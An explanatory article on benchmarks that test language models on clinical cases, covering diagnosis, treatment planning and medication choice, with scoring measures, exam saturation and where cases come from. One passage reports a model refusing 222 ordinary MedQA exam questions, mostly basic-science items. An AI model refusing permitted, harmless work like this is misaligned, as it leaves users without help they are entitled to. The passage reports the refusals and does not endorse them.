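# Case-Based Clinical Decision-Making Benchmarks for Language Models: Diagnosis, Treatment Planning and Medication Choice

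## What a case-based clinical benchmark is

A case-based clinical benchmark is a fixed set of patient cases with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare what language models propose for each patient. A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, takes in text and produces text. Here the input is a patient's history, symptoms, examination findings and test results, and the output is a diagnosis, a list of further tests, a treatment plan or a prescription. The scoring rule compares that output with an answer key, which may hold one right answer per case, a list of rated actions or a spread of expert opinions.

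### The steps of a clinical decision

*Beyond MedQA* (Xiao, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of such tests, describes clinical decision-making as a process of many steps, in which a doctor gathers facts from different sources and keeps weighing them until they support a diagnosis and a treatment. The process starts with the patient's history, which covers the current complaint, when it began, past illnesses, current drugs and allergies. Symptoms are what the patient reports, and signs are what the doctor finds on examination, such as a fever or a crackling sound in the lung. The doctor uses this information to form a differential diagnosis, the list of conditions that could explain the findings and have not been ruled out. Blood tests and scans shorten the list, or sometimes lengthen it, until the doctor settles on a working diagnosis that is firm enough to act on but still open to revision.

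Treatment comes next, and if it includes a drug, the prescription has to give the dose, route into the body, frequency and duration. At follow-up, the doctor checks whether the patient is getting better and, if not, goes back to the differential. Doctors use the term "management" for tests, drugs, procedures, advice, referral and follow-up together.

Some benchmark designers score each step of a case separately, because an error at one step can spoil good work at another. A model might write a correct prescription for a disease the patient doesn't have, or make the right diagnosis and then prescribe ten times the right dose. *ClinicalMC* (Hou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides 7,079 patient records and published case reports into triage (choosing the hospital department), tests, preliminary diagnosis, differential diagnosis, treatment, reassessment and final diagnosis, each with its own measure.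 Its English-language patients go through about five rounds of care on average, while most benchmarks stop at one.

### The exam question

For years the standard test was much simpler. *What Disease does this Patient Have?* (Jin, Pan and colleagues, 2020) introduced MedQA, a collection of multiple-choice questions from real and mock medical licensing exams. The English part has 12,723 questions from the United States, 1,273 of them reserved for testing. The researchers removed one wrong option from each US question, leaving four, so random guessing scores 25%.

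Of 100 sampled US questions, 98 described a patient. One patient is a 27-year-old man with three days of pain on urination after unprotected sex on a trip. His urine contains white blood cells, but the culture grows nothing, and the model must pick the cause from a list that includes chlamydia, lupus and tuberculosis. Another question requires the model to recognise ALS, a fatal nerve disease, from a wasted arm and a stiff leg, then choose the gene mutation associated with it. A short written case like these is called a vignette, and its writer has usually edited it to include the information needed to answer the question.

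The best system of 2020 scored 36.7%. *AgentClinic* (2024), which introduced a later benchmark, reports that scores rose from 38.1% in September 2021 to 90.2% in November 2023, compared with a human pass mark of 60% and an expert score of 87%. *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* (2023) describes how a combination of prompting techniques produced the 90.2% result with GPT-4, a general-purpose OpenAI model, without extra medical training. A few months later, a medical version of Google's Gemini that could search the web reached 91.1%, according to *Capabilities of Gemini Models in Medicine* (2024).

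After that, scores had little room to rise. Vals AI, a company that tests models, had OpenAI's o1 in first place on its *MedQA* leaderboard in April 2026, with 96.5%. GPT 5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, both much newer, scored within 0.2 points of it. Vals AI has since archived the test as saturated, meaning that scores are so close to the maximum that they no longer separate good models from better ones, and it does not run new releases on it. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) ran fourteen models in September 2026. The top two, Qwen 3.7 Plus and GPT-5.6 Luna, tied at 94.7%, and Qwen 3.5 9B, a model small enough for a hospital to run on its own machines, got 91.9%.

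Even scores near the ceiling depend on how a test is run and scored. Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (July 2026), in *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, found that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was right on 96.6% of the MedQA questions it answered. It refused 222 of the 1,273 questions, mostly basic-science items, and counting refusals as errors lowers its score to 79.7%. Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model, scored 89.9% in Nananukul and Kejriwal's runs but 43.3% in those of Vals AI. Neither source explains the gap. The Vals AI test included versions of the questions with racial stereotypes added, and it required answers in a fixed format, which can affect scores a good deal. Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Medmarks*, saw models lose marks in early trials for correct choices in the wrong format.

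Developers still report MedQA scores when they release new models; Google's *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) gives 95.1% for Gemini 3.0 Pro. Sellers also quote the scores to buyers. In *System Health Leads the Industry in Accuracy on MedQA*, Kang and Dulout (2026) did so for their company's own product, using a sample of 500 questions. A hospital choosing a tool also needs to know what each query costs, how long an answer takes and whether performance holds outside the place where the tool was developed. McKinney, Vu and colleagues (2026) include all three in their account of evaluation, *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare*. For a regulator, a benchmark result is at most early evidence. McKinney and colleagues describe stages of evidence that start with tests on past cases, continue with silent use alongside real care, and end with randomised comparison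 against routine care.

### One patient, four tasks

In an invented case, a 68-year-old woman has had a fever, a cough with rusty sputum and growing breathlessness for three days. Ten years ago, a penicillin tablet gave her hives and a wheeze within an hour. She has chronic kidney disease, with a creatinine clearance (a measure of how fast the kidneys filter the blood) of 30 mL per minute, around a third of the healthy rate. Her temperature is 38.9 °C and her blood oxygen is low. The doctor hears crackles over the lower right lung, and an X-ray shows a white patch there. She has pneumonia and needs to be admitted to hospital.

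As an exam item, her case would end like this:

> Which antibiotic is most appropriate?
> (A) Amoxicillin-clavulanate (B) Gentamicin (C) Levofloxacin (D) Nitrofurantoin

Real items look much the same. One question in the data of Jin and colleagues concerns a pregnant woman with a urinary infection and a penicillin allergy, and its options are four drug names with no dose or route. The answer, levofloxacin, can be found by elimination: amoxicillin is a penicillin, gentamicin can damage the kidneys, and nitrofurantoin works only in the bladder. A correct choice suggests that the model can connect an allergy with a class of drugs. It isn't evidence that the model would have thought of levofloxacin without seeing the name, or that it knows how much to give. When Nananukul and Kejriwal withheld the options, average accuracy over three exam sets fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. Many doctors would instead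 give this woman ceftriaxone, a relative of penicillin that rarely causes a reaction in people with her allergy, but the exam writer avoids that disagreement by leaving it off the list.

Another version of the case omits the X-ray and the diagnosis, and the model must list the conditions that could explain her illness, most likely first. Pneumonia should come first, with a blood clot in the lung, heart failure and fluid overload from her failing kidneys lower down. This version tests whether the model considers a dangerous alternative. But her penicillin allergy doesn't affect the list, so a model that overlooked it could still get full marks.

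When asked for a full plan, the model has to work out what needs deciding. A good answer covers admission, oxygen, blood cultures, an antibiotic, avoidance of painkillers such as ibuprofen that strain the kidneys, repeat kidney tests and a follow-up visit. This format can reveal both errors of omission (leaving out an action the patient needs) and errors of commission (recommending an action that does more harm than good). Full plans are harder to grade because two competent doctors will write different ones, so a person or another language model has to judge whether an answer is good enough. A vague answer can also seem competent. For example, "start levofloxacin, adjusted for kidney function" reads well but doesn't give a dose.

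Asking for the drug, dose and route requires the model to give a specific dose, but it leaves out how often the drug should be given. The usual prescription is levofloxacin 750 mg intravenously once a day. For patients with this woman's level of kidney function, the US label keeps the dose at 750 mg but extends the interval from 24 hours to 48. A benchmark that scored drug, dose and route but not frequency would therefore give full marks to a prescription for twice as much drug as she should get. The answer key must also accept alternatives, such as moxifloxacin, which needs no kidney adjustment. Because the request includes the diagnosis, the result doesn't show whether the model would have recognised pneumonia.

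### Sorting the tasks

Xiao and colleagues sort tasks by clinical background, which is the information the model starts with, and clinical question, which is the form of answer it has to give. Tasks get harder as either one gets closer to clinical practice.

| | Clinical background | Clinical question |
|---|---|---|
| Typical of exams | None: a bare question of fact | True or false |
| Typical of exams | Precise: an edited vignette | Multiple choice |
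| Closer to practice | Rich: long records, images, irrelevant results | Short answer, such as a disease name or a dose |
| Closer to practice | Incomplete: the model must ask for more | Open-ended |

All four versions of the pneumonia case have a precise background, and only the question changes, from multiple choice through short answers (the differential and the prescription) to an open-ended plan. A designer could also vary the background. The model could be given the woman's whole hospital record, including years of blood results unrelated to her lungs, or it could start with only "I have a fever and a cough" and have to find out the rest. A model that never asks about allergies might then prescribe amoxicillin despite her allergy. This mistake is much harder to detect when the vignette states the allergy. Most datasets in the survey still combined a precise background with multiple choice.

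Hou and colleagues use a coarser division, between exam-based benchmarks such as MedQA, which mainly test knowledge, and clinical case-based ones, which are meant to reproduce the work of a clinic. These categories overlap. Nearly every US question in MedQA describes a patient, and CRAFT-MD, which Hou and colleagues list among the clinical benchmarks, turns cases from MedQA into conversations. Benchmarks are therefore better classified by what the model has to do with a case than by where the case came from.

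### The basic measures

Accuracy, the share of questions answered correctly, is usually adequate for multiple-choice questions, but it misleads when one answer is rare. In an example from McKinney and colleagues, a condition appears in 5% of patient notes, so a model that always answers "no" is 95% accurate but misses every case.

Lists of actions need other measures. Suppose the answer key for the pneumonia plan contains 8 actions, and a model recommends 10, 6 of which are in the key.

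- Precision is the share of recommended actions that are right: 6 of 10, or 0.60.
- Recall is the share of right actions that the model recommended: 6 of 8, or 0.75.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), here 0.67. It stays close to the lower value. A model that listed 40 actions, including all 8 right ones, would have a recall of 1.0, a precision of 0.20 and an F1 of only 0.33.
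- Exact match gives credit only when the whole set is right, with nothing missing and nothing extra. This plan gets zero. If a model produced a perfect set in 5 cases out of 20, its exact-match score would be 25%.

Recall alone rewards long lists. Hou and colleagues scored first-round test ordering on recall, and on their English cases Apollo2-7B, a small medical model, led with 72.8%, against 28.2% for GPT-5-mini. That score may reflect good judgement or just a habit of ordering everything, because recall doesn't penalize unnecessary tests. F1 does, but it penalizes a missed antibiotic no more than a missed follow-up visit. When missed items matter more than superfluous ones, or the reverse, McKinney and colleagues suggest the Tversky index, which weights the two errors differently.

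Scores on different measures also can't be compared. In ClinicalMC, GPT-5-mini scored 61.7% for triage and 13.2% for first-round treatment plans, but triage is scored by accuracy and treatment by overlap, the number of shared items divided by the number of distinct items across both lists. The pneumonia plan would have an overlap of 6 ÷ 12, or 0.50. The model's overall average of 46.9% mixes these measures with recall and F1, so it is hard to say what it is a percentage of.

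Cohen's kappa measures how far two judges agree beyond what chance would produce, which is useful when people write a benchmark's answer key or grade the answers. The formula is (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement). Suppose two doctors each review 100 model answers and accept 80. They both accept 70 and both reject 10, so they agree on 80%. Two judges who accepted 80% at random would agree 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the time, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) ÷ 0.32, or about 0.38, much lower than the raw agreement. When senior clinicians checked a sample of the ClinicalMC cases for quality, their kappa was 0.85. They passed 93.3% of the cases, a rate at which chance agreement is about 87%. If the kappa refers to that pass-or-fail verdict, any two of them must have agreed on roughly 98 cases in 100.

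## How far medical exam scores predict clinical decisions

Exam scores separate weak models from strong ones, but they are a poor guide to which of several strong models will make the best decisions about patients. A doctor who passes the exam has also spent years with patients under the supervision of senior colleagues, who watched them take histories and write prescriptions. A model has no such record, so anyone who infers its clinical skill from an exam score is relying on the exam alone.

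In psychology, a test has construct validity if it measures what its users say it measures. MedQA measures how often a model picks the best option from a short list, but its users often treat the score as a measure of clinical reasoning. The position paper *Medical large language model benchmarks should prioritize construct validity* calls on benchmark designers to put construct validity first. *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* (2026) argues that licensing exams do not adequately reflect the complexity and diversity of practice. It sorts medical uses of AI into five categories, including decision support, note writing and communication with patients. Exam questions resemble only the decision support category.

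Exam scores could still predict clinical decisions even if the exams don't resemble clinical work. An eye test looks nothing like driving, yet someone who fails it shouldn't drive. Judging whether exam scores are predictive requires knowing how much they change when the questions change, and whether they correlate with scores on clinical cases.

### Changing the questions

A model that works out its answer from the patient's findings should keep its score when only the form of the question changes. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) replaced the correct option in 100 MedQA questions with "None of the other answers". A clinician checked whether the new option was correct, which left 68 usable questions. Six models answered both versions, with a prompt that encouraged step-by-step reasoning.

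| Model | Original questions | Right option replaced | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.6% | 83.8% | 8.8 |
| o3-mini | 95.6% | 79.4% | 16.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.2% | 61.8% | 26.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 92.6% | 58.8% | 33.8 |
| GPT-4o | 85.3% | 48.5% | 36.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.9% | 42.6% | 38.2 |

After the replacement, a model can no longer succeed by recognising a familiar answer that goes with the findings, and has to rule out every remaining option. Bedi and colleagues read the drop as a sign that the models rely on patterns in their training data.

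The data don't quite support a conclusion that strong. Exam questions often ask for the most appropriate option, so a candidate used to that convention may pick the least bad answer when all of them are wrong. Doctors might also find it harder to reject every option, and the study had no human comparison. The sample is also small, and the 95% interval for Llama's drop runs from 27 to 51 points. For someone choosing a model, the more useful result is that DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash tied on the original questions but finished 25 points apart on the changed ones.

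Removing information from a question tests whether a model needs it to answer. The *Nature Medicine* study *Evaluating the robustness and readiness of large frontier models in health AI applications* (June 2026) removed images from questions and altered other parts of the input. If a model correctly answers an X-ray question without the X-ray it depends on, the model got the answer from another source, such as the wording, the answer options or a memory of the question from training.

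MedQA contains an accidental version of this experiment, because some of its questions refer to pictures that the dataset doesn't include. In *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions*, Freyer, Glauert and colleagues (2026) flagged 108 of the 1,273 test questions as possibly missing a picture. Their best model scored 96.86% in October 2026, or about 40 errors, so it must have answered at least 68 of the 108 correctly without a picture.

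That doesn't prove memorisation, because Freyer and colleagues didn't check whether each question needed its picture. *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Ren, Fan and colleagues, 2026) includes several of these questions, and some depend on the picture much more than others. One describes a breathless man who takes amiodarone, a heart drug known to scar the lungs, and asks what a breathing test will show. The missing chest X-ray would only confirm what the text already suggests. Another asks for the cause of a woman's heart symptoms from a graph of pressure and volume in her left ventricle. The text gives little more than her age, breathlessness and palpitations, so a model that answers correctly without the graph is probably guessing well or remembering.

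Shuffling the options is a milder change that isolates the effect of their position. For *Medmarks*, Warner and colleagues ran most of their multiple-choice benchmarks three times, once in the original order and twice with the options shuffled, and measured the spread between the highest and lowest scores. On M-ARC, a small and difficult set of questions, Grok 4 had a spread of 11 points. Some of that could be randomness in the model's output, so they repeated the test without shuffling, and the spread was 2 points. GPT-5.1 had a spread of 5 points with shuffling and 3 without, so chance may account for much of that model's variation.

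The researchers also compared two versions of another exam set, MedBullets, one with four options and one with an extra wrong option. Scores fell on the longer version, and smaller models tended to lose more. The options were also shuffled, so the result doesn't separate the effect of the extra option from the effect of the new order. The expected score from guessing also falls from 25% to 20%. But a doctor who knows the right drug shouldn't be much affected by a fifth option.

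### Correlations across models

These experiments reveal weaknesses in exam scores but don't show whether models with higher scores make better decisions, which requires comparing many models. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht et al., 2025) compared 31 models using the December 2025 version of its benchmark, which scores advice on questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists. The benchmark's safety score falls with the number and severity of harmful errors, including actions the model left out. The paper then compared the models' benchmark results with their scores on public leaderboards.

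Safety scores on NOHARM correlated with scores on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions (Pearson's r = 0.61), and on LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers (r = 0.64). Pearson's r runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relation. MedQA scores correlated with only one NOHARM measure, restraint (r = 0.51).

An r of 0.61 means that a linear relationship with the GPQA-Diamond score accounts for only 37% (0.61 squared) of the variation in safety. If both scores follow a normal distribution, then in a randomly chosen pair of models, the one with the higher GPQA-Diamond score will be the safer one about 71% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The estimate is also imprecise. Its 95% interval would run from about 0.33 to 0.79 if the 31 models were independent, but models from the same company aren't.

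Restraint, which resembles precision, is the share of recommended actions that experts rated as appropriate rather than uncertain. A model that recommends only a few obvious steps will have high restraint but may omit something the patient needs. In NOHARM, safety was highest at moderate restraint and declined when restraint was higher or lower. The model with the most restraint, OpenAI's o3-mini, came from a group with lower median safety than the other models. So the one link between MedQA and NOHARM doesn't mean that models with better exam results gave safer advice.

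The missing link between MedQA and safety is weak evidence too, because a ceiling on exam scores lowers a correlation by itself. Suppose that exam and safety scores have an r of 0.8 over a broad range of models, from poor to excellent. A researcher then looks only at the good ones, whose exam scores spread 0.3 times as widely. If the underlying relation stays the same, the new correlation is

r′ = r × u ÷ √(1 − r² + r² × u²)

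where u is the ratio of the two spreads. With r = 0.8 and u = 0.3, r′ is 0.37. Nothing about the exam or the patients has changed, but the exam now appears to predict very little.

Chance also affects exam rankings more when scores are near the ceiling, so a safety score can't correlate well with those rankings. In *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models*, four models scored between 95.6% and 97.2% on 793 questions from Japan's national medical exam. About 13 questions separated the highest score from the lowest, and no difference between any two models was statistically significant.

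Nearly all of the models in the December version of NOHARM were less than a year old, so their MedQA scores were probably close together. GPQA-Diamond isn't a medical test, but it may have predicted NOHARM results better because the models' scores on it still differed more. Leaderboard scores are also noisy, and Llama 4 Maverick's two very different MedQA results are an extreme example.

### Models that took both kinds of test

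Ren and colleagues avoided some of these problems by testing a group of small models themselves, on both exams and hospital cases. Their hospital test, MR-Bench, uses 1,000 admissions from MIMIC-IV, a large database of anonymised American hospital records, with 250 from each of four periods. Models receive a patient's diagnoses, history, allergies and the drugs taken before admission. In one task, they fill a gap in the list of drugs the hospital prescribed, and in the other, they choose the procedures the patient should have.

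Each question has eight options, and several can be right. For the woman with pneumonia, the model might see most of her hospital drug list and have to pick the missing antibiotic from eight names. The researchers preferred wrong options that interact badly with the right ones, so knowing that a drug treats the disease may not be enough to answer correctly.

Nineteen models with fewer than 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) were tested on both MedQA and MR-Bench. Their MedQA scores ranged from 43.1% to 78.1%, well below the ceiling, and their MR-Bench averages ranged from 26.9% to 43.6%. The correlation between the two sets of published scores is about 0.57. When exam scores are not near the ceiling, then, they do predict performance on hospital cases, but they account for only about a third of the variation.

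The model with the higher MedQA score can be the worse one on MR-Bench. BioMed-R1-8B scored 76.9% on MedQA, against 56.2% for Med42-v2-8B, but Med42 was slightly ahead on MR-Bench, by 41.7% to 39.7%. Google's MedGemma 4B, a version of Gemma 3 4B with extra medical training, scored 59.7% on MedQA, against 46.2% for its base model. On MR-Bench it scored 26.9%, against the base model's 37.1%, mostly because it chose procedures badly.

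MedGemma wasn't typical, since 10 of the 13 medically trained models beat their base models on both MedQA and MR-Bench. Most of those 10 started from Llama models, which were weak on hospital cases and so had more room to improve. Ren and colleagues suspect that training data taken largely from exams, or written by other models, may not reflect the complexity of real records.

Large models were tested only on MR-Bench. GPT-5 scored highest at 64.1%, and Gemini 3.0 Pro came second at 61.3%, but Google separately reports 95.1% on MedQA for the same Gemini model.

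Rankings can also change between closed and open-ended questions. Warner and colleagues rank models on *Medmarks* by win rate, roughly how often each one beats the others. Gemini 3 Pro Preview came first on the part with checkable answers, which is mostly multiple choice. On the open-ended part, it came eighth of the twelve models tested, while GPT-5.2 rose from fifth to first. However, GPT-5 mini helped to grade most of the open-ended answers and may have favoured other OpenAI models.

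The choice of test also affects whether specialised clinical tools appear better than general-purpose models. In a study covered by TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments*, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 outperformed two clinical tools, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, on several medical benchmarks. But in a 2026 revision of NOHARM, clinical retrieval tools, which search medical sources before they answer, did better as a group than the four best general models. Differences in the products tested could explain part of the reversal.

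### Newer models and stricter scoring

One objection is that these failures are limited to older models. Newer models have since replaced all six that Bedi and colleagues tested, and the two reasoning models among the six, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, lost much less accuracy than the others. Newer models also do better on clinical cases. GPT-4o scored 50.6% on MR-Bench, 13.5 points below GPT-5. Over several generations of models, exam scores and clinical scores have risen together.

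Newer models generally do better, but that doesn't help much in choosing between current ones. When Wu and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro in late 2025, it was the newest model in their comparison, yet its safety score was only average among models from companies other than OpenAI. More reasoning doesn't always help either. Warner and colleagues found that OpenAI's gpt-oss models improved on all but two benchmarks when allowed to reason for longer, and one of the two exceptions was a none-of-the-above test.

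Newer models also remain sensitive to changes that shouldn't matter. For the 2026 revision of NOHARM, doctors wrote 1,000 variants of 100 cases, changing details that didn't affect the right advice. All the models did worse on the variants, though the clinical retrieval tools' scores fell less than the general models' scores. This is stronger evidence than the results on altered exam questions, because the models were recent and had to give advice on a patient.

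A stronger reply to the critics of exams is that the scoring rule could explain much of the drop. A question with eight options and several right answers is harder to get fully right than a question with one right answer. Suppose a model judges each option correctly 95% of the time, and its errors are independent. Under exact match, it gets all eight right in only 0.95⁸ of cases, or 66%. A fall from 95% to the low sixties could therefore come mostly from the scoring rule rather than from weaker medical skill. MR-Bench also takes its answers from what the hospital actually did, so a model loses marks for choosing a reasonable drug that those doctors didn't use.

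The answer format also affects scores, as Nananukul and Kejriwal found when they withheld the answer options. The gap between a model's exam and hospital scores is therefore a poor measure of how much clinical skill it lacks. Changes in rank are better evidence, because the same scoring rule applies to every model on a given test. Strict scoring alone probably doesn't explain why MedGemma beats its base model on one test and loses to it on the other.

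Stricter formats, such as open-ended questions and all-or-nothing scoring, are often closer to clinical work. Doctors don't choose drugs from a list of four options, and a prescription with one dangerous item is unsafe even if the other items are correct. Benchmark designers have to decide which difficulties are part of the clinical task and which come from the test format.

### What an exam score is still good for

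Exams remain useful for ruling models out. A model that misses a third of MedQA probably has gaps in basic medicine that will show up in its treatment plans. The correlation among Ren and colleagues' small models supports this use, since their exam scores varied enough to distinguish the models. Hospitals that want a model small enough to run on their own machines choose from that range more often than buyers of the largest commercial models do.

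A harder exam can restore some of the difference in scores between stronger models. Across the models in *Medmarks*, the average score was 78.4% on MedQA but only about 24% on MedXpertQA, a set of specialist-level questions. Harder questions leave more room for scores to rise, but they don't solve the problem of construct validity, because the model still chooses from a list of answers it is given.

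Exams are also an easy way to check whether a change has damaged a model. The questions are public, scoring needs no human or language-model grader, and developers can run the same test before and after each update. Warner and colleagues did this with compressed versions of Qwen3 30B-A3B, which store the model's numbers less precisely to save memory. Storing them in 8 bits made little difference to the scores, while one 4-bit version scored slightly lower on most of the benchmarks.

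Ren and colleagues found a larger drop in ClinicalGPT-R1, a medically trained model that scored 43.1% on MedQA, compared with 58.2% for the general model it was built on. When they asked it how to stop a cough, it gave sensible advice, repeated it several times, and then went on to a question about the sodium-potassium pump and a problem in set theory. They concluded that the released files were probably faulty.

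## Choosing the cases

Benchmark designers who want a better test than an exam first have to decide where the patient cases will come from. The source determines what information the model sees, which illnesses appear and often which answer counts as correct. A scoring rule can't restore information that the source left out. Designers have mostly used six sources. One of them, the eConsult, is a written question from a primary care doctor to a specialist, who replies based on the patient's record.

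| Source | What it captures | What it leaves out | Likely effect on scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published case reports and case conferences | Real, difficult patients with a firm final diagnosis | Ordinary illness, and findings that led nowhere | Lower because the diseases are rare, higher because the facts are tidy and public |
| Teaching vignettes | One clear decision | Missing or contradictory information | Higher |
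| Hospital records | Large numbers of real patients and test results | What the doctor saw at the bedside, and often the reason for a choice | Higher if the notes name the diagnosis, lower if the answer key rejects reasonable alternatives |
| eConsults | Problems that a doctor needed help with | Emergencies, and problems the first doctor could solve | Lower than for routine care |
| Clinicians' chats with a model | The way doctors put questions to an AI system | Problems the doctor didn't notice | Unclear, but may favour the product the doctors were using |
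| Cases written or generated for the test | Whatever the designer wants to cover, including local conditions | Whatever the writer doesn't think of | Higher if the questions follow textbook associations |

### Cases written with hindsight

Suppose a man tells his doctor that he is tired, and also mentions a sore knee, a new job, bad sleep and a craving for salt. Months later, a specialist finds that he has Addison's disease, a failure of the adrenal glands. The published report will describe the tiredness, the salt craving, the dark creases in his palms and the low sodium in his blood, and will probably leave out the knee and the job. Even if the report is accurate, its author has already picked out the few facts that matter, so a model that names Addison's disease after reading it has solved an easier problem than the doctor faced.

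People who know a diagnosis tend to overestimate how likely they would have been to predict it. *Hindsight Bias* (Dawson, Arkes and colleagues, 1988) looked for this effect at clinicopathologic conferences, where a doctor reasons through a written case before learning the answer. Researchers now use cases from such conferences to score models' diagnoses.

Hindsight can distort the answer key as well. In *Using case vignettes*, 191 participants, most of them emergency physicians, judged the quality of care in four written cases whose endings varied. In three of the four, ratings were lower when the patient did badly. A panel that knows how a case ended may therefore mark down a plan that was sensible at the time. The remedy is to hide the ending from the people who write and rate the answers. *Preclinical curriculum of prospective case-based teaching with faculty- and student-blinded approach*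 describes a medical course that took a similar approach, hiding the outcome from instructors as well as students.

### What hospital records give away

Notes made during care contain less hindsight, but doctors write the discharge summary, the most convenient source of cases, at the end of the stay. Ma, Ye and colleagues (2024) built *CLIBENCH* from discharge notes in MIMIC-IV, the American hospital database that also supplied the cases for MR-Bench. They deleted the sections that described later events, such as the discharge examination and the updated drug list, and an expert checked every record in the test set. This removes plain statements of the answer, but the patient's history comes from the same note, and the doctor who wrote it may have known the diagnosis when deciding what to include.

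*EarlyDx* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cuts the record by time instead. It takes 154,834 emergency visits from MIMIC-IV and keeps only what happened before the patient was admitted to hospital. This early record often still contained the answer, and 43% of the diagnoses it directly supported appeared in it word for word. In one sample case, where the answer is subarachnoid haemorrhage (SAH), a bleed around the brain, the patient's main complaint reads "SAH, Transfer" and the scan report gives the full name.

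General-purpose and medical models, used without extra training on these records, found 37–65% of the diagnoses named in the text but only 3–31% of those not named. A clinician did about equally well on both, at 45% and 48%. The exact figures are doubtful because they are hard to reconcile with the main results, in which Claude Opus 4.8 found 83% of all supported diagnoses. Still, every automated system did worse when the diagnosis wasn't named.

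Records can also include diagnoses that couldn't be derived from what was known at admission, for example because they depended on a culture result that came back later. Li and colleagues used a language model to identify these, and their scoring excludes the 30.4% of recorded diagnoses that it flagged. The answer key comes from billing codes, which omit diseases that the doctor sensibly suspected and then ruled out, so a model loses marks for mentioning them. The clinician's F1 of 0.31, below GPT-5.5's 0.40, reflects the key more than the clinician's skill, because the clinician listed 2.6 diagnoses per patient and the key has about 1.4.

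Doctors' decisions also aren't always right. For procedures, tests and drugs, Ma and colleagues used the first orders after admission as the answer key. If a hurried doctor had given amoxicillin to the woman with pneumonia and a penicillin allergy, a model that chose levofloxacin would be marked wrong. Even considered advice from specialists needs checking. When Wu and colleagues had other specialists review the eConsult replies for NOHARM, the reviewers made minor changes to the advice or added missing details in 61% of cases. Some changes were acceptable alternatives, which would have counted as errors under a key copied from the original reply.

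### Which patients get in

*Simulating Viva Voce Examinations to Evaluate Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chiu, Pitis and van der Schaar, 2025) drew on case reports from 260 journals, and clinicians then screened the cases for accuracy, suitable difficulty and educational value. Selection by journals and screening by clinicians both improve the questions, but they also make the patients less typical. Journals, for example, have little reason to publish a report of an ordinary chest infection.

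How common a disease is among the chosen cases can have a large effect on a score. Suppose a model flags a rare disease in 90% of the patients who have it and in 10% of those who don't. In a benchmark where half the patients have the disease, 90% of its flags are correct. If the model behaves the same way in a clinic where one patient in 1,000 has the disease, fewer than 1% of its flags are correct, and it raises about 110 false alarms for every case it catches.

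Benchmarks built from billing codes miss many rare diseases. According to *MIMIC-RD* (2026), more than half the codes in Orphanet, a catalogue of rare diseases, have no direct equivalent in the standard billing codes. The researchers searched the doctors' notes instead and had four medical students check the results.

Filtering records by disease also creates an artificial population. MIMIC-CDM, a 2024 benchmark, includes only patients with appendicitis, pancreatitis, cholecystitis (an inflamed gallbladder) or diverticulitis (inflamed pouches in the bowel wall). As *We Need More Realistic Benchmarks for AI Models in Medicine* explains, all four diseases cause abdominal pain, and telling them apart takes an examination, blood tests and scans. This makes them useful for comparing how models use evidence. But emergency doctors also see patients whose abdominal pain has one of dozens of other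 causes, or no cause that anyone can find.

eConsults are closer to the questions that doctors might put to an AI system. Wu and colleagues started with 4,356 of them, sent at Stanford in 2023 and 2024. Three doctors sampled these for cases with enough detail and clinical importance, and found 149 candidates. The final set has 100, ten from each of ten specialties. The problems are mostly puzzling but not urgent, because a doctor who knows how to treat a bladder infection doesn't write to a specialist about it. The results may not carry over to simple complaints or to patients in hospital. Conversations with a chatbot, which OpenAI's *HealthBench Professional* uses, have a similar gap, since a doctor has to notice a problem before asking about it.

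The choice of hospital also affects which answers count as correct. MIMIC-IV comes from one medical centre in Boston, so the benchmark's standard reflects that centre's doctors' preferences and coders' habits. Li and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on other visits to the same hospital, and it reached an F1 of 0.51, well ahead of GPT-5.5. But when each model could give up to five diagnoses, Claude Opus 4.8 found 81% of the supported ones and the small model only 54%. Some of the small model's lead came from learning how few diagnoses this hospital records. It had probably learned some medicine as well, because copying the diagnoses of the most similar past patient gave an F1 of only 0.13. Testing the same model on a second hospital's records would help separate the two explanations.

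Wu and colleagues tried to limit Stanford's influence by assigning reviewers from different institutions. But most of the specialists who rated the possible actions worked in academic medical centres, where practice may differ from that in a small rural clinic.

### Nearly a million questions, or 507

Xie, Han and colleagues (2026) wanted a large benchmark, so they built the 960,067 questions in *EHRBench* automatically from coded diagnoses, procedures and prescriptions. The patient records came from MIMIC-III, MIMIC-IV and a private collection at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta.

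A small medical model, HuatuoGPT-o1-8B, picked out pairs of seemingly related events, such as high blood sugar and insulin. The researchers kept a pair only if a database of statements extracted from medical abstracts contained evidence for it and none against it. They also removed options intended to be wrong if they might be right based on the database. Each surviving pair became a template for up to 16 questions, mostly reworded versions with four, five or six options. The full set of questions therefore comes from at least 60,000 templates.

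The questions are much narrower than "clinical decision" suggests. In one example, a patient has high blood sugar and a tracheostomy (a surgical opening in the windpipe), and the model must choose between magnesium sulfate, insulin, ceftriaxone and furosemide. A medical student could answer that without knowing anything else about the patient. In the diagnosis task, the model must infer a hidden diagnosis from others coded for the same hospital stay, which tests whether it knows which diseases tend to occur together. For the woman with pneumonia, the model might be given "pneumonia" and "chronic kidney disease", but not her temperature, X-ray or creatinine clearance.

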